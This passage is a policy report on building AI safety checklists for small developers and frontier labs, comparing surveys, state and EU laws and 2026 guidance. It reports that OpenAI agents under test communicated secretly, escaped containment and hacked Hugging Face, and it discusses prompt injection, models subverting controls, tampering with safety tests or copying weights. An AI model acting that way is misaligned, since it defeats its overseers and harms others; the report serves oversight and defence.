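The three failures that developers rated lowest are the three most common in the database. A checklist ordered by those ratings would start with inspecting the fine-tuning data, then testing for leaks, then researching what the model's maker trained it on. Checking that the product gives right answers would come sixth. Limits on what the product is for would come last and would probably be cut from a short list. If the checklist were ordered by how often incidents occur in the database, checking the answers would come first, limits on use would come third, and all the data items would fall in the bottom half.

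In the survey, 81% of respondents called unintended use very or extremely important, and the eight average ratings differ by at most 0.35 of a point, so the ratings don't show that developers are indifferent to misuse. The interviews match the incidents better than the survey does. Of the 16 interviewees, 13 brought up harmful or biased output, and only seven brought up fine-tuning data.

### Why the incident order needs correcting

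The incident database mostly records what people outside a company can see. A rejected job applicant can report the rejection but not the skewed training data behind it, so the case looks like biased output. A leak that nobody notices is never recorded. Gao and colleagues attribute the low counts of data failures to this user-facing view. The 7.6% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for fine-tuning data.

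The categories also overlap, because one incident could get several labels. The researchers assigned 1,350 labels to the 874 incidents, so the percentages add up to about 155. Unreliable output and unintended use occurred together in 15.1% of incidents, which is nearly half of all unintended-use cases. In these incidents, people used software for something outside its purpose, and it also failed. Either a better test or a firmer limit on use might have prevented such a case. Together, the two categories cover about two-thirds of the database.

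The incidents also involve a different mix of products from the ones the survey respondents build. Software that works with language accounts for 38% of the incidents but 71% of the respondents' projects, and Gao and colleagues' representative reliability failure is a self-driving car that runs red lights. A booking chatbot's risks may therefore be quite different from those in the database. Counting incidents also gives a fatal crash the same weight as an embarrassing answer.

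Incidents are still the better guide to which items should come first. But a low incident count is a poor reason to drop privacy from the list, since leaks can do serious harm, the database undercounts them, and the basic precautions take little effort.

### Which precautions developers skip

Reminders are least useful for things people already do. Survey respondents rated how often they took each precaution on a four-point scale, and scored themselves highest on ensuring dataset quality (3.25) and following security practices (3.24). More than 80% treated each of these two as regular or priority work.

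Developers scored lowest on collecting users' feedback about failures (2.86), and 12.8% never collected it. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to a feeling that collecting feedback isn't a software engineer's job. But several open-source developers who ran their whole project also said they released it "as is" and rarely went back to what users reported. Testing was a low priority for 16% when the concern was the model's behaviour, and for 27% when it was misuse.

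There is less evidence that developers neglect the first stage, choosing a model. The survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Five interviewees mentioned reading up on a model's risks and three mentioned working out which users the product might hurt, so neither practice has a survey score.

### A model list

The twelve items below follow from that evidence, and four more apply to products that can act on their own. Nobody has tested the list with a working team. The quantities are judgements about what two people can manage, and each item would still need a named owner, a deadline and a form of proof.

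**Choosing the model**

| Item | Harm it addresses | Least that a two-person team does |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits on use | People rely on the product for a job it can't do | Write half a page on who the product is for and which uses it rules out, and build the limits into the product |
| Read the model maker's documents | The model is unsuitable, or its files contain malicious code | Read the model's description and licence, list what they leave out, and download only from the maker's own account |
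| Record model and data versions | Nobody can reproduce a failure or notice a change | Keep one dated file naming the exact model version, its source and every dataset |

For the clinic's booking chatbot, the half page might say that the chatbot makes and changes appointments but does not judge whether chest pain can wait. A line in the terms of service is a weak way to enforce that limit. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. If a patient asks about chest pain, the chatbot should decline to answer and give them a number to call.

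Reading the documents includes checking the file format. One interviewee checked model-loading scripts for malicious code and preferred SafeTensors, a format that stores a model's weights without executable code.

The version record matters because a supplier can change a model it hosts without the customer changing any code. In its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests recording the versions of underlying models, how the organisation gets access to them, and any known problems.

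**Building and testing**

| Item | Harm it addresses | Least that a two-person team does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and protect personal data | Private information leaks | Strip out the details that the model doesn't need, encrypt the rest, and find out what the model's supplier keeps |
| Test on the product's own cases | Wrong answers | Write 50 realistic requests with correct answers, and decide in advance how many errors would stop the release |
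| Test for harmful or unequal output | Abuse and discrimination | Repeat some of those requests with the names, dialects and languages of likely users, and compare the results |
| Try to misuse it | Stolen data, harmful content | Spend two hours each trying to get round its rules or extract another customer's records, and keep the transcripts |
| Keep a person in charge of consequential decisions | Over-reliance on the software | List the decisions that could cost someone a job, money or medical care, and block each until a person has checked the facts |

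Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for the 50 requests. One interviewee told Gao and colleagues that the available benchmarks often don't match what a project does. Another took test material from transcripts of customer-support conversations, which a small firm may already have. Choosing the pass mark before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result. NIST likewise suggests setting minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on release.

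Even a small test can reveal unequal output. One interviewee's team made speech-recognition software for children in rural areas and worked with local organisations to collect recordings of the children's accents. A two-person firm may not be able to arrange that, but it can ask five people with different accents to try the product.

The item on human review includes the words "checked the facts" to guard against automation bias, the excessive deference to automated systems that NIST warns about. A manager who sees only the recommendation to dismiss someone is likely to approve it, while one who has to open the employee's records first has at least a chance of noticing a mistake.

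**Running the product**

| Item | Harm it addresses | Least that a two-person team does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports from people it affects | Failures that the developers never see | Offer a simple way to report a problem, and have one person read and log the reports every week |
| Read a sample of real use | Worsening performance, new kinds of misuse | Read 20 exchanges a week with personal details hidden |
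| Re-test after every change | An update breaks something that worked | Run the saved tests again whenever the model, its instructions or its data change |
| Be able to switch it off | A failure continues while the team looks for a fix | Rehearse the shutdown once, and keep another way for customers to get the service |

A product can affect people who do not use it. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program never sees the program's screen, so they cannot use a "report a problem" button there. The employer would have to put contact details for reporting problems in the rejection letter.

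**Extra items for agents.** If the chatbot can cancel appointments as well as talk about them, it is an agent that acts through tools, and a wrong answer becomes a wrong action. The team should also:

- give the agent access only to the tools and records that its job requires, with permission to read but not change them wherever that is enough;
- require a person's approval before any payment, deletion or other step that is hard to undo;
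- plant a hostile instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read, and check that it doesn't obey;
- log every action, and cap how many the agent can take in an hour.

The planted instruction tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that a model is likely to retrieve. NIST notes that researchers have used it to steal data and run malicious code on other people's machines. An agent that passes one such test may still be vulnerable to the next attack, so the limits on access matter more than the test.

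The evidence for this group is weaker than for the rest because Gao and colleagues did not study agents. They suspect, though, that when a product chains several models together, improving one could change how another behaves. A team building such a product should re-test the whole chain after each change.

Open-source projects need a different version of the third stage, because the people who write the software usually don't run it. They can't read a sample of conversations on other people's computers or switch the product off, but they can publish the limits on use and the known failures with each release, keep a public page for reporting problems, and mark unsafe versions as withdrawn. Whoever deploys the software is then responsible for reading samples, human review and shutdown, and the project should state this clearly in its instructions.

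### How existing lists compare

Several organisations already offer developers voluntary lists. Deon, the ethics checklist that Gao and colleagues discuss, is a small program that writes 21 items into a project's folder. Twelve of the items, which DrivenData documents in *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, concern collecting, storing and analysing data, an emphasis close to what the developers' ratings would produce. One item covers unintended use, and human review of high-stakes decisions appears only as an example within the item on monitoring.

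DrivenData's checklist deliberately leaves out anything that is purely good statistical practice, so no item simply requires a team to check that the model's answers are right, although half of the incidents involve reliability. It also doesn't cover choosing somebody else's model, recording its version or limiting an agent's tools. Most items are prompts for discussion, and DrivenData asks contributors not to propose anything as specific as "remove social security numbers from data", even though a team with no safety specialist needs roughly that level of detail.

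Policymakers should copy Deon's rule that anyone who proposes a new checklist item must cite a published case in which neglecting it led to actual harm.

Australia's guidance overlaps most with the model list. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) sets out six essential practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The short version, for organisations new to AI, divides these into 13 actions for getting started and 17 next steps. The first 13 include testing before release, channels for complaints and the ability to shut a system down.

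But the Centre wrote these practices for "organisational leaders and governance people", and they leave gaps for programmers. The testing action leaves the team to decide what to test and sets no pass mark. Deliberate attempts to break the system appear only in the next steps, and no action in the short version covers setting limits on a product's use. The version for teams that build or customise AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, fills some of these gaps. It covers documenting intended uses and foreseeable misuse, recording where each model came from and how it has changed, and controlling which tools a system can reach. It is also much longer, and many of its entries begin with words like "create, document and communicate a process".

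NIST offers far more material. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance on generative AI has more than 200 actions across 12 categories of risk, from false statements to help with making weapons. But a small firm would still lack a starting point, because NIST says not every action applies to every organisation and leaves each one to work out which do. It also says the actions mainly address governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents, because its working group concentrated on those subjects.

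NIST's website says that the agency is also revising the parent document, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and that the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A national checklist that relied on NIST for its item on discrimination could lose the text that supports that item.

A checklist drawn from interviews has different gaps. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people at companies in Ireland and the UK that use AI in their main business, and turns the problems they raised into 19 pairs of challenge and action. Some of the actions are sound for companies of any size, such as limiting the points where outside programs can get in. Others are written for large companies, such as setting up a "cross-functional AI steering committee"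 when departments don't talk to each other. Only two of the 15 interviewees worked at firms that clearly had 500 employees or fewer.

This checklist starts from what professionals worry about, and its coverage reflects that. Several of the 19 actions concern data, but none covers setting limits on a product's use or collecting reports from the people it affects. For models that state falsehoods, the action is to use good, current data and watch the output for anomalies, with no test on the product's own cases before release. McCormack and colleagues interviewed no machine-learning engineers, and they offer the checklist as a flexible guide, not a standard.

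### The burden on a small team

Judging by the quantities in the tables, the model list would take two people about a working week before launch and a couple of hours a week afterwards, but this is a guess because nobody has timed it. That is a real expense for a firm with no revenue yet. "We don't have a big budget," one of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said of working at a small company. Much of the work, such as writing 50 test requests, takes about as long at a firm of two as at a firm of 2,000, so the same checklist takes up a far larger share of the smaller firm's staff time.

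Policymakers could ask less of developers whose products pose lower risks. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recommends compliance measures in proportion to a product's intended use, its risks and its field, from entertainment to healthcare and finance. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources offers a practical version of this in its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which includes a screening tool that helps an organisation decide how much oversight each use of AI needs. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre treats drafting marketing emails and assessing job applications as separate uses that need separate checks, even if both involve the same model.

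Scaling has to follow the use and not the size of the firm. Two people can build software that screens applicants for a hundred employers. Firms also have an obvious reason to rate themselves as low-risk, so the sorting should depend on facts that an outsider could confirm:

- Does the product make or influence decisions about people?
- Does it handle health or financial records?
- Can it act without a person's approval?

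A firm that answers no to all three questions might use only five items: limits on use, the version record, tests on its own cases, user reports and the off switch. A firm that answers yes to any of them would use the full list, and one that answers yes to the last would also add the items for agents.

Templates save time too. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *AI register template* (2026) gives organisations a table for recording their AI systems, what each one is for and who is accountable for it. Deon produces its checklist with a single command. Templates help most with record-keeping, which developers tend to put off, and much less with testing, because a template can't supply the 50 questions that a particular clinic's patients will ask. Sample answers in a template could even make things worse, since a hurried team can leave them in.

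Developers would save the most by relying on the model supplier's own tests and documents, since it makes little sense for thousands of small firms each to check whether the same model can produce abusive content. Australia's short guidance tells buyers to ask for proof that a system has been properly tested. The longer version tells them to request the test methods and results and compare these with their own standards.

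Suppliers' documents are often poor, and survey respondents named this among their chief complaints. Some developers rely on a supplier's reputation instead. One interviewee said that many people choose Meta's models, and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." In McCormack and colleagues' study, 10 of the 15 interviewees complained that they had to trust blindly that other companies were compliant. The study's checklist recommends regular audits of suppliers, but a two-person firm cannot realistically audit the company that trained its model.

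A supplier's evidence can also cover only the model itself. It may show how often the model produces insults, but not whether the booking page shows one patient another's appointments, because that depends on code the supplier has never seen. A small firm could reasonably accept documented results for general abuse and bias, then spend its own time on the cases, users and records specific to its product.

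Tkeshelashvili and Saade argue that compliance can pay for itself by avoiding fines and winning trust. They cite four fines issued under European data protection law in December 2024, totaling about €250 million. Fines that large are a poor guide to what a two-person firm could lose, and such a firm may reasonably bet that no regulator will ever look at it.

Policymakers could shift some of the work to suppliers by requiring them to publish test results in a standard form. Gao and colleagues think full openness from the makers of proprietary models is unlikely in the near term. They consider it more feasible to require downstream developers to provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. That would add to the small firm's paperwork, though a firm that keeps the version record would already have written most of it.

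## Choosing items for companies that train the most capable models

A frontier developer has no supplier whose tests it can rely on, and thousands of smaller firms rely on the tests it runs. Anyone drafting a checklist for such a company can start from the requirements that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already listed, which overlap heavily. But most entries tell the company what to write about rather than what to do. The lists also concentrate on a model's release, while a widely reported accident in July 2026 happened during testing.

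### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover software that discriminates against job applicants, however many people it harms.

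In full, the ten topics that a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover are:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in response to the results;
4. reviewing those results and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
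5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round its overseers.

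The report that goes with each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company usually has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

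Only these last duties would fit on a checklist almost unchanged, because they name an action, a recipient and a deadline.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The most useful difference for a checklist is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules, so it could turn a heading such as "using third parties" into a specified action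 without a new statute.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also known as SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this a significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits starting in 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

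This kind of audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. It does not directly test whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

The most detailed list is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

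The chapter has ten commitments. A signatory adopts a safety framework, identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It puts both safety and security mitigations in place. It reports on the model to the EU's AI Office, assigns responsibility for risk within the company, reports serious incidents, and keeps records, publishing summaries where necessary. Every signatory must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

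The requirement to decide whether risk is acceptable is the largest departure from California's law, SB 53. A signatory must define risk levels in advance, compare its model with them, and hold the model back or add mitigations if the risk is too high. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses test results to decide whether to release a model. It does not itself forbid release after a bad result, although the company's own framework might.

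| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | First duties 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Published July 2025; signing is optional |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same revenue test | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
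| **Safety framework** | Published | Published | Required from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| **Who sets the risk thresholds** | The company | The company | The company | The company, which must justify them |
| **Outside assessment** | Company describes its approach | No audit | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
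| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours in the law as first signed | Reporting required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for New York's revenue test, and the firm's earlier guide, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, is the source for the 72-hour figure. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere.

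### What experts put first

A law shows what legislators could agree on, which may not be what works best. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 mitigations that developers could adopt. The experts judged how well each would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Eight measures stood out because experts strongly agreed that they would work and often included them in a preferred set of ten. The range below for each measure runs from the lowest to the highest level of agreement across the four risks.

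| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk | Does a law or the EU Code require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Yes, for serious incidents |
| Assessing risk before release | 70–86% | Yes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% | Yes, in California, and in Illinois from 2027 |
| Having outsiders assess how the company runs its tests | 63–83% | Not specifically |
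| Having outsiders audit the model before release | 62–87% | In the EU Code, with exceptions |
| Governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | In general terms |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | 51–84% | Not specifically |
| Red lines set by a third party that halt the work | 51–78% | No |

These percentages are opinions from 2024, and nobody measured whether the mitigations reduced harm. The experts also had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it. Ontario's hospitals show how much can go wrong when those assumptions fail. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so the feasibility ratings barely distinguish easy measures from hard ones. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, worked in industry, where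 they would have seen what such measures cost to run.

The survey is still useful for ranking checklist items. Its experts came from several fields, and they rated outside scrutiny highly for risks from bias as well as weapons. But none of the eight priorities is specific to a company's training or internal use of a model. That omission was reasonable in 2024 because few models could do much unsupervised.

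### What the lists leave out

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents being tested used an unauthorised message board to communicate, escaped the test's limits, and hacked Hugging Face, the model registry. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons committee, described the incident in a letter to Britain's AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

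California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the escape. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the incident is very large. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers would have to work out whether the escape met all of those conditions, and a state that wants to learn from near-disasters should not make reporting depend on their answer.

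In October, three US agencies set a much lower threshold for what counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, includes any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside. It also defines near misses. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for the most capable systems. The voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and they are closer to a checklist than any of the state laws.

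Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also sees the problem as starting before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", especially because risks now emerge during development. It considers new practices and controls for that period the most urgent. Rather than mandate them, it plans to develop them with companies and other governments, and hopes they will later become formal standards.

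Internal use presents a related difficulty, because a company can use a model on its own code and experiments well before the public sees it, and can give it access to systems that no customer would get. A model that misbehaves there could tamper with the safety tests or copy its own weights, and nobody outside the company would know to ask about it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must therefore cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

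The fullest inventory of what is missing comes from a different House of Commons committee. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, names ten gaps:

- no definition of unacceptable harms or of how much risk is tolerable;
- no legal power for the government to get access to models;
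- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
- no proof of safety before release;
- no mandatory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- poor liability and redress for people who are harmed;
- weak protection for whistleblowers.

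A checklist can't fill all of these gaps. Access to models, the power to halt a deployment, liability, and protection from being sacked all need legislation. Ticking a box that says "we accept liability", for example, would have no effect in court. Defining tolerable risk is a political decision. The other five gaps concern what a company does or fails to do, and each can become one or more checklist items.

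### A model list

The sixteen items below combine the legal duties, the experts' priorities and the practices proposed in 2026. "Required" means that the action is mandatory under one of the laws or the EU Code, which binds only companies that sign it. "Required in outline" means that the company must have and follow some practice of this kind, but it can be weaker than the one the item describes. "Voluntary" practices are ones that companies already use or that a government recommends. "Proposed" practices have been advocated in print but are not widely used.

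| Stage | Item | What the company does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Set capability levels | Write down which test results will trigger stronger safeguards or a halt | Required in outline: California, EU Code |
| | Protect the weights | List everyone who can copy them, and pay outside experts to try to steal them | Required in outline: California, EU Code |
| | Filter the training data | Remove material that is mainly useful for making weapons | Voluntary |
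| **During training** | Contain the model | Allow only the network connections and passwords that the task needs | Voluntary |
| | Test partway through | Run short tests for dangerous abilities at points fixed in advance | Required: EU Code |
| | Justify continuing | Write down why the next stage of training is safe, and have someone outside the training team approve it | Proposed |
| **Internal use** | Approve wide internal use | Have a named executive read the test results and sign the decision | Required in outline: California |
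| | Monitor internal agents | Log what they do, plant some misbehaviour to see if the monitor catches it, and rehearse a shutdown | Voluntary |
| | Inform the government | Send a summary of the risks every three months, including the model's part in building its successor | Risk summary required: California; the rest proposed |
| **Release** | Let outsiders test the model | Give an independent team a stated number of days and deep technical access | Required with exceptions: EU Code |
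| | Attack the safeguards | Have testers try to get past the filters and account checks, and keep the results | Required in outline: EU Code |
| | Publish the results | Summarise the assessments, and state what outsiders did | Required: California |
| | Delay releasing weights | Offer the model through the company's own servers before anyone can download it | Proposed |
| **After release** | Report incidents and near misses | Tell the government by a fixed deadline, including about escapes that hurt nobody | Incidents required: California, EU Code; near misses voluntary |
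| | Commission a yearly audit | Have an independent auditor compare the company's records with its framework | Required: Illinois, from 2028 |
| | Give staff a safe way to speak up | Run an anonymous channel for reporting dangers | Required: California |

New York's duties would add it to many of the "required" entries in January 2027. No company has tried the list as a whole.

Four of the entries involve choices that the table is too small to explain.

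**Containing a model during training.** Companies now train agents by letting them attempt long tasks on real computers, so an agent may find a way out of its test environment during training. Containment seemed unnecessary at this stage when models only produced text, because they could do little until someone used them. The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends designing controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. This means blocking every network connection except those on a short approved list, sending the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, and discarding the machines after each task. After an incident, the company should verify that the containment works before restarting the agents.

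OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar sequence as the company's own practice. The sequence starts with isolated environments during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and then adds protections against misuse at release. This is evidence that the items are feasible at one large company, but OpenAI is also the company whose agents escaped in July. The document shows what OpenAI intends, and an inspector would need the logs to see how well the safeguards work.

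**Justifying the next stage of training.** The most demanding item on the list also comes from OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents in which a model pursued unintended aims. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation safety cases will be hard, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

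The checklist item would require only that the document exists and that an independent person has approved it before the run continues. Expert reviewers would have to judge whether its argument is sound, because a safety case can exist and still be inadequate, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft was.

**Testing by outsiders.** Outside testers can miss a great deal if they have only an ordinary customer's access. Uuk and colleagues describe giving auditors technical access that lets them fine-tune the model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to do so, and further training can remove the refusal. Auditors who just type questions would measure only the model's tendency to refuse. The item should specify how many days auditors get and what kind of access, since a company in a hurry will be tempted to reduce both.

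Microsoft's December policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), goes further and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, arguing that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. This is a good argument for government testing of weapons and cyberattack risks, where the relevant knowledge is often secret. But Microsoft can also afford such testing far more easily than a new competitor could.

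**Releasing weights.** A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do neither, and anyone with enough skill can train the safeguards away. One of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey was therefore a staged release, in which the company serves the model from its own computers to a growing number of users before it publishes any weights. The delay has little downside if the model turns out to be harmless. The objections are that it only helps if somebody uses the time to look for problems, and that a company in another country may publish the weights of a comparable model anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, which are beyond the reach of British law.

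The checklist items on misuse can draw on the most existing practice. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from a research centre on AI governance, identifies five safeguards that developers now use: filtering the data before training, training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, controlling who gets access, and evaluating it before release. A checklist should require more than one of them because they fail in different ways. For example, someone who steals a model avoids the account checks, but the model was still trained on filtered data.

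### Items that depend on what a model can do

Applying all sixteen items at full strength to every model would waste effort. A model that can barely write working code doesn't need the strictest security, and a company required to provide it would have less money to secure a model that does. Safety frameworks deal with this by making some actions conditional on test results. SB 53 expressly allows thresholds with several tiers.

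A conditional item for biological weapons might apply once a model can give someone with an ordinary biology degree enough help to make a known pathogen. The company defines this level before training. Testing for it directly would be a crime, so the company chooses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems that stump most graduates, and sets the score that will count as reaching the level. If the model reaches that score, nobody outside the test team may use it until the company has switched on every protection in a specified set. These might be stricter security for the weights, a filter on biological questions, and identity checks for researchers who need the filter lifted.

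A high score on a capability test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted it poorly. Users may also make the model more capable later by giving it better tools or training it further, which is why the survey's definition of a pre-release risk assessment includes such enhancements. A sensible checklist item therefore sets the trigger some way below the dangerous level and treats an inconclusive result as if the model had reached the trigger.

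Laws mostly use the computing power spent on training as their trigger instead. A company knows how many operations a training run used and can't easily dispute the number. But the number is a poor guide to danger. Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, however capable it is. In the law's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A checklist could use a computing threshold to decide which companies must run the tests, set low enough to include models that turn out to be unexpectedly dangerous, and then use the test results to decide which other items apply.

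### Who sets the levels

At present each company decides what level of danger is too high. Under California law, a company whose model is about to cross that level can raise it, provided that it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would know about the change, but the law would not prevent it. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model would have an obvious motive to raise the level.

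*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have the government choose the items. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly says that decisions about the risks society accepts "must ultimately rest with Government".

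Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which a technician can measure. No equivalent quantity exists for a model's ability to help a terrorist, which weakens the nuclear comparison, and the tests used instead can go out of date within months. The companies know most about these tests, which is much of the case for leaving the details to them. The experts in the 2024 survey were also somewhat cautious about having a third party set red lines. Only 51% supported this for one of the four risks, though 78% did for another.

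Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision is divided into three parts: which harms count, how much protection each level of danger requires, and which test results show that a model has reached that level. SB 53 already defines the harms by law, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. How much protection to require is also a public question, because the harm would fall on people other than the company's shareholders. Only the choice of test results depends mainly on technical knowledge. For that part, a company could propose the tests and independent reviewers could reject them.

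This division needs a government with enough skilled people to judge the proposals. Even Britain, which has one of the strongest testing bodies, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Where no government can yet impose that requirement, a checklist could make a company's own promise harder to back out of by having the company set the levels before training begins and barring it from loosening them for any model already in training.

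## Writing an item that can be carried out and checked

A checklist item has to tell a developer what to do and let an outsider check later whether they did it. A promise to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous commits a frontier developer to very little unless it specifies which test counts, what score is too high and who stops the run. A two-person firm whose checklist says "test for harmful output" has the same problem on a smaller scale.

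### Why high-level policy is hard to act on

An item is often unclear because it leaves a single word undefined. Gao and colleagues interviewed a developer, P9, who had to follow a ban on "untrusted" third-party libraries that didn't define "untrusted". Two people under that ban could make opposite decisions about the same library and both believe they had complied.

Other policies set no threshold. Gao and colleagues found that developers had trouble keeping deployed models up to date partly because they had no concrete thresholds for when an update was necessary. A rule to "monitor the model and update it when necessary" doesn't help them, because it still leaves them to decide when an update is necessary.

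Many policies also leave out who is responsible for each task. "Outputs must be reviewed before release" doesn't assign the review to anyone, and in a two-person firm, each person can assume the other did it.

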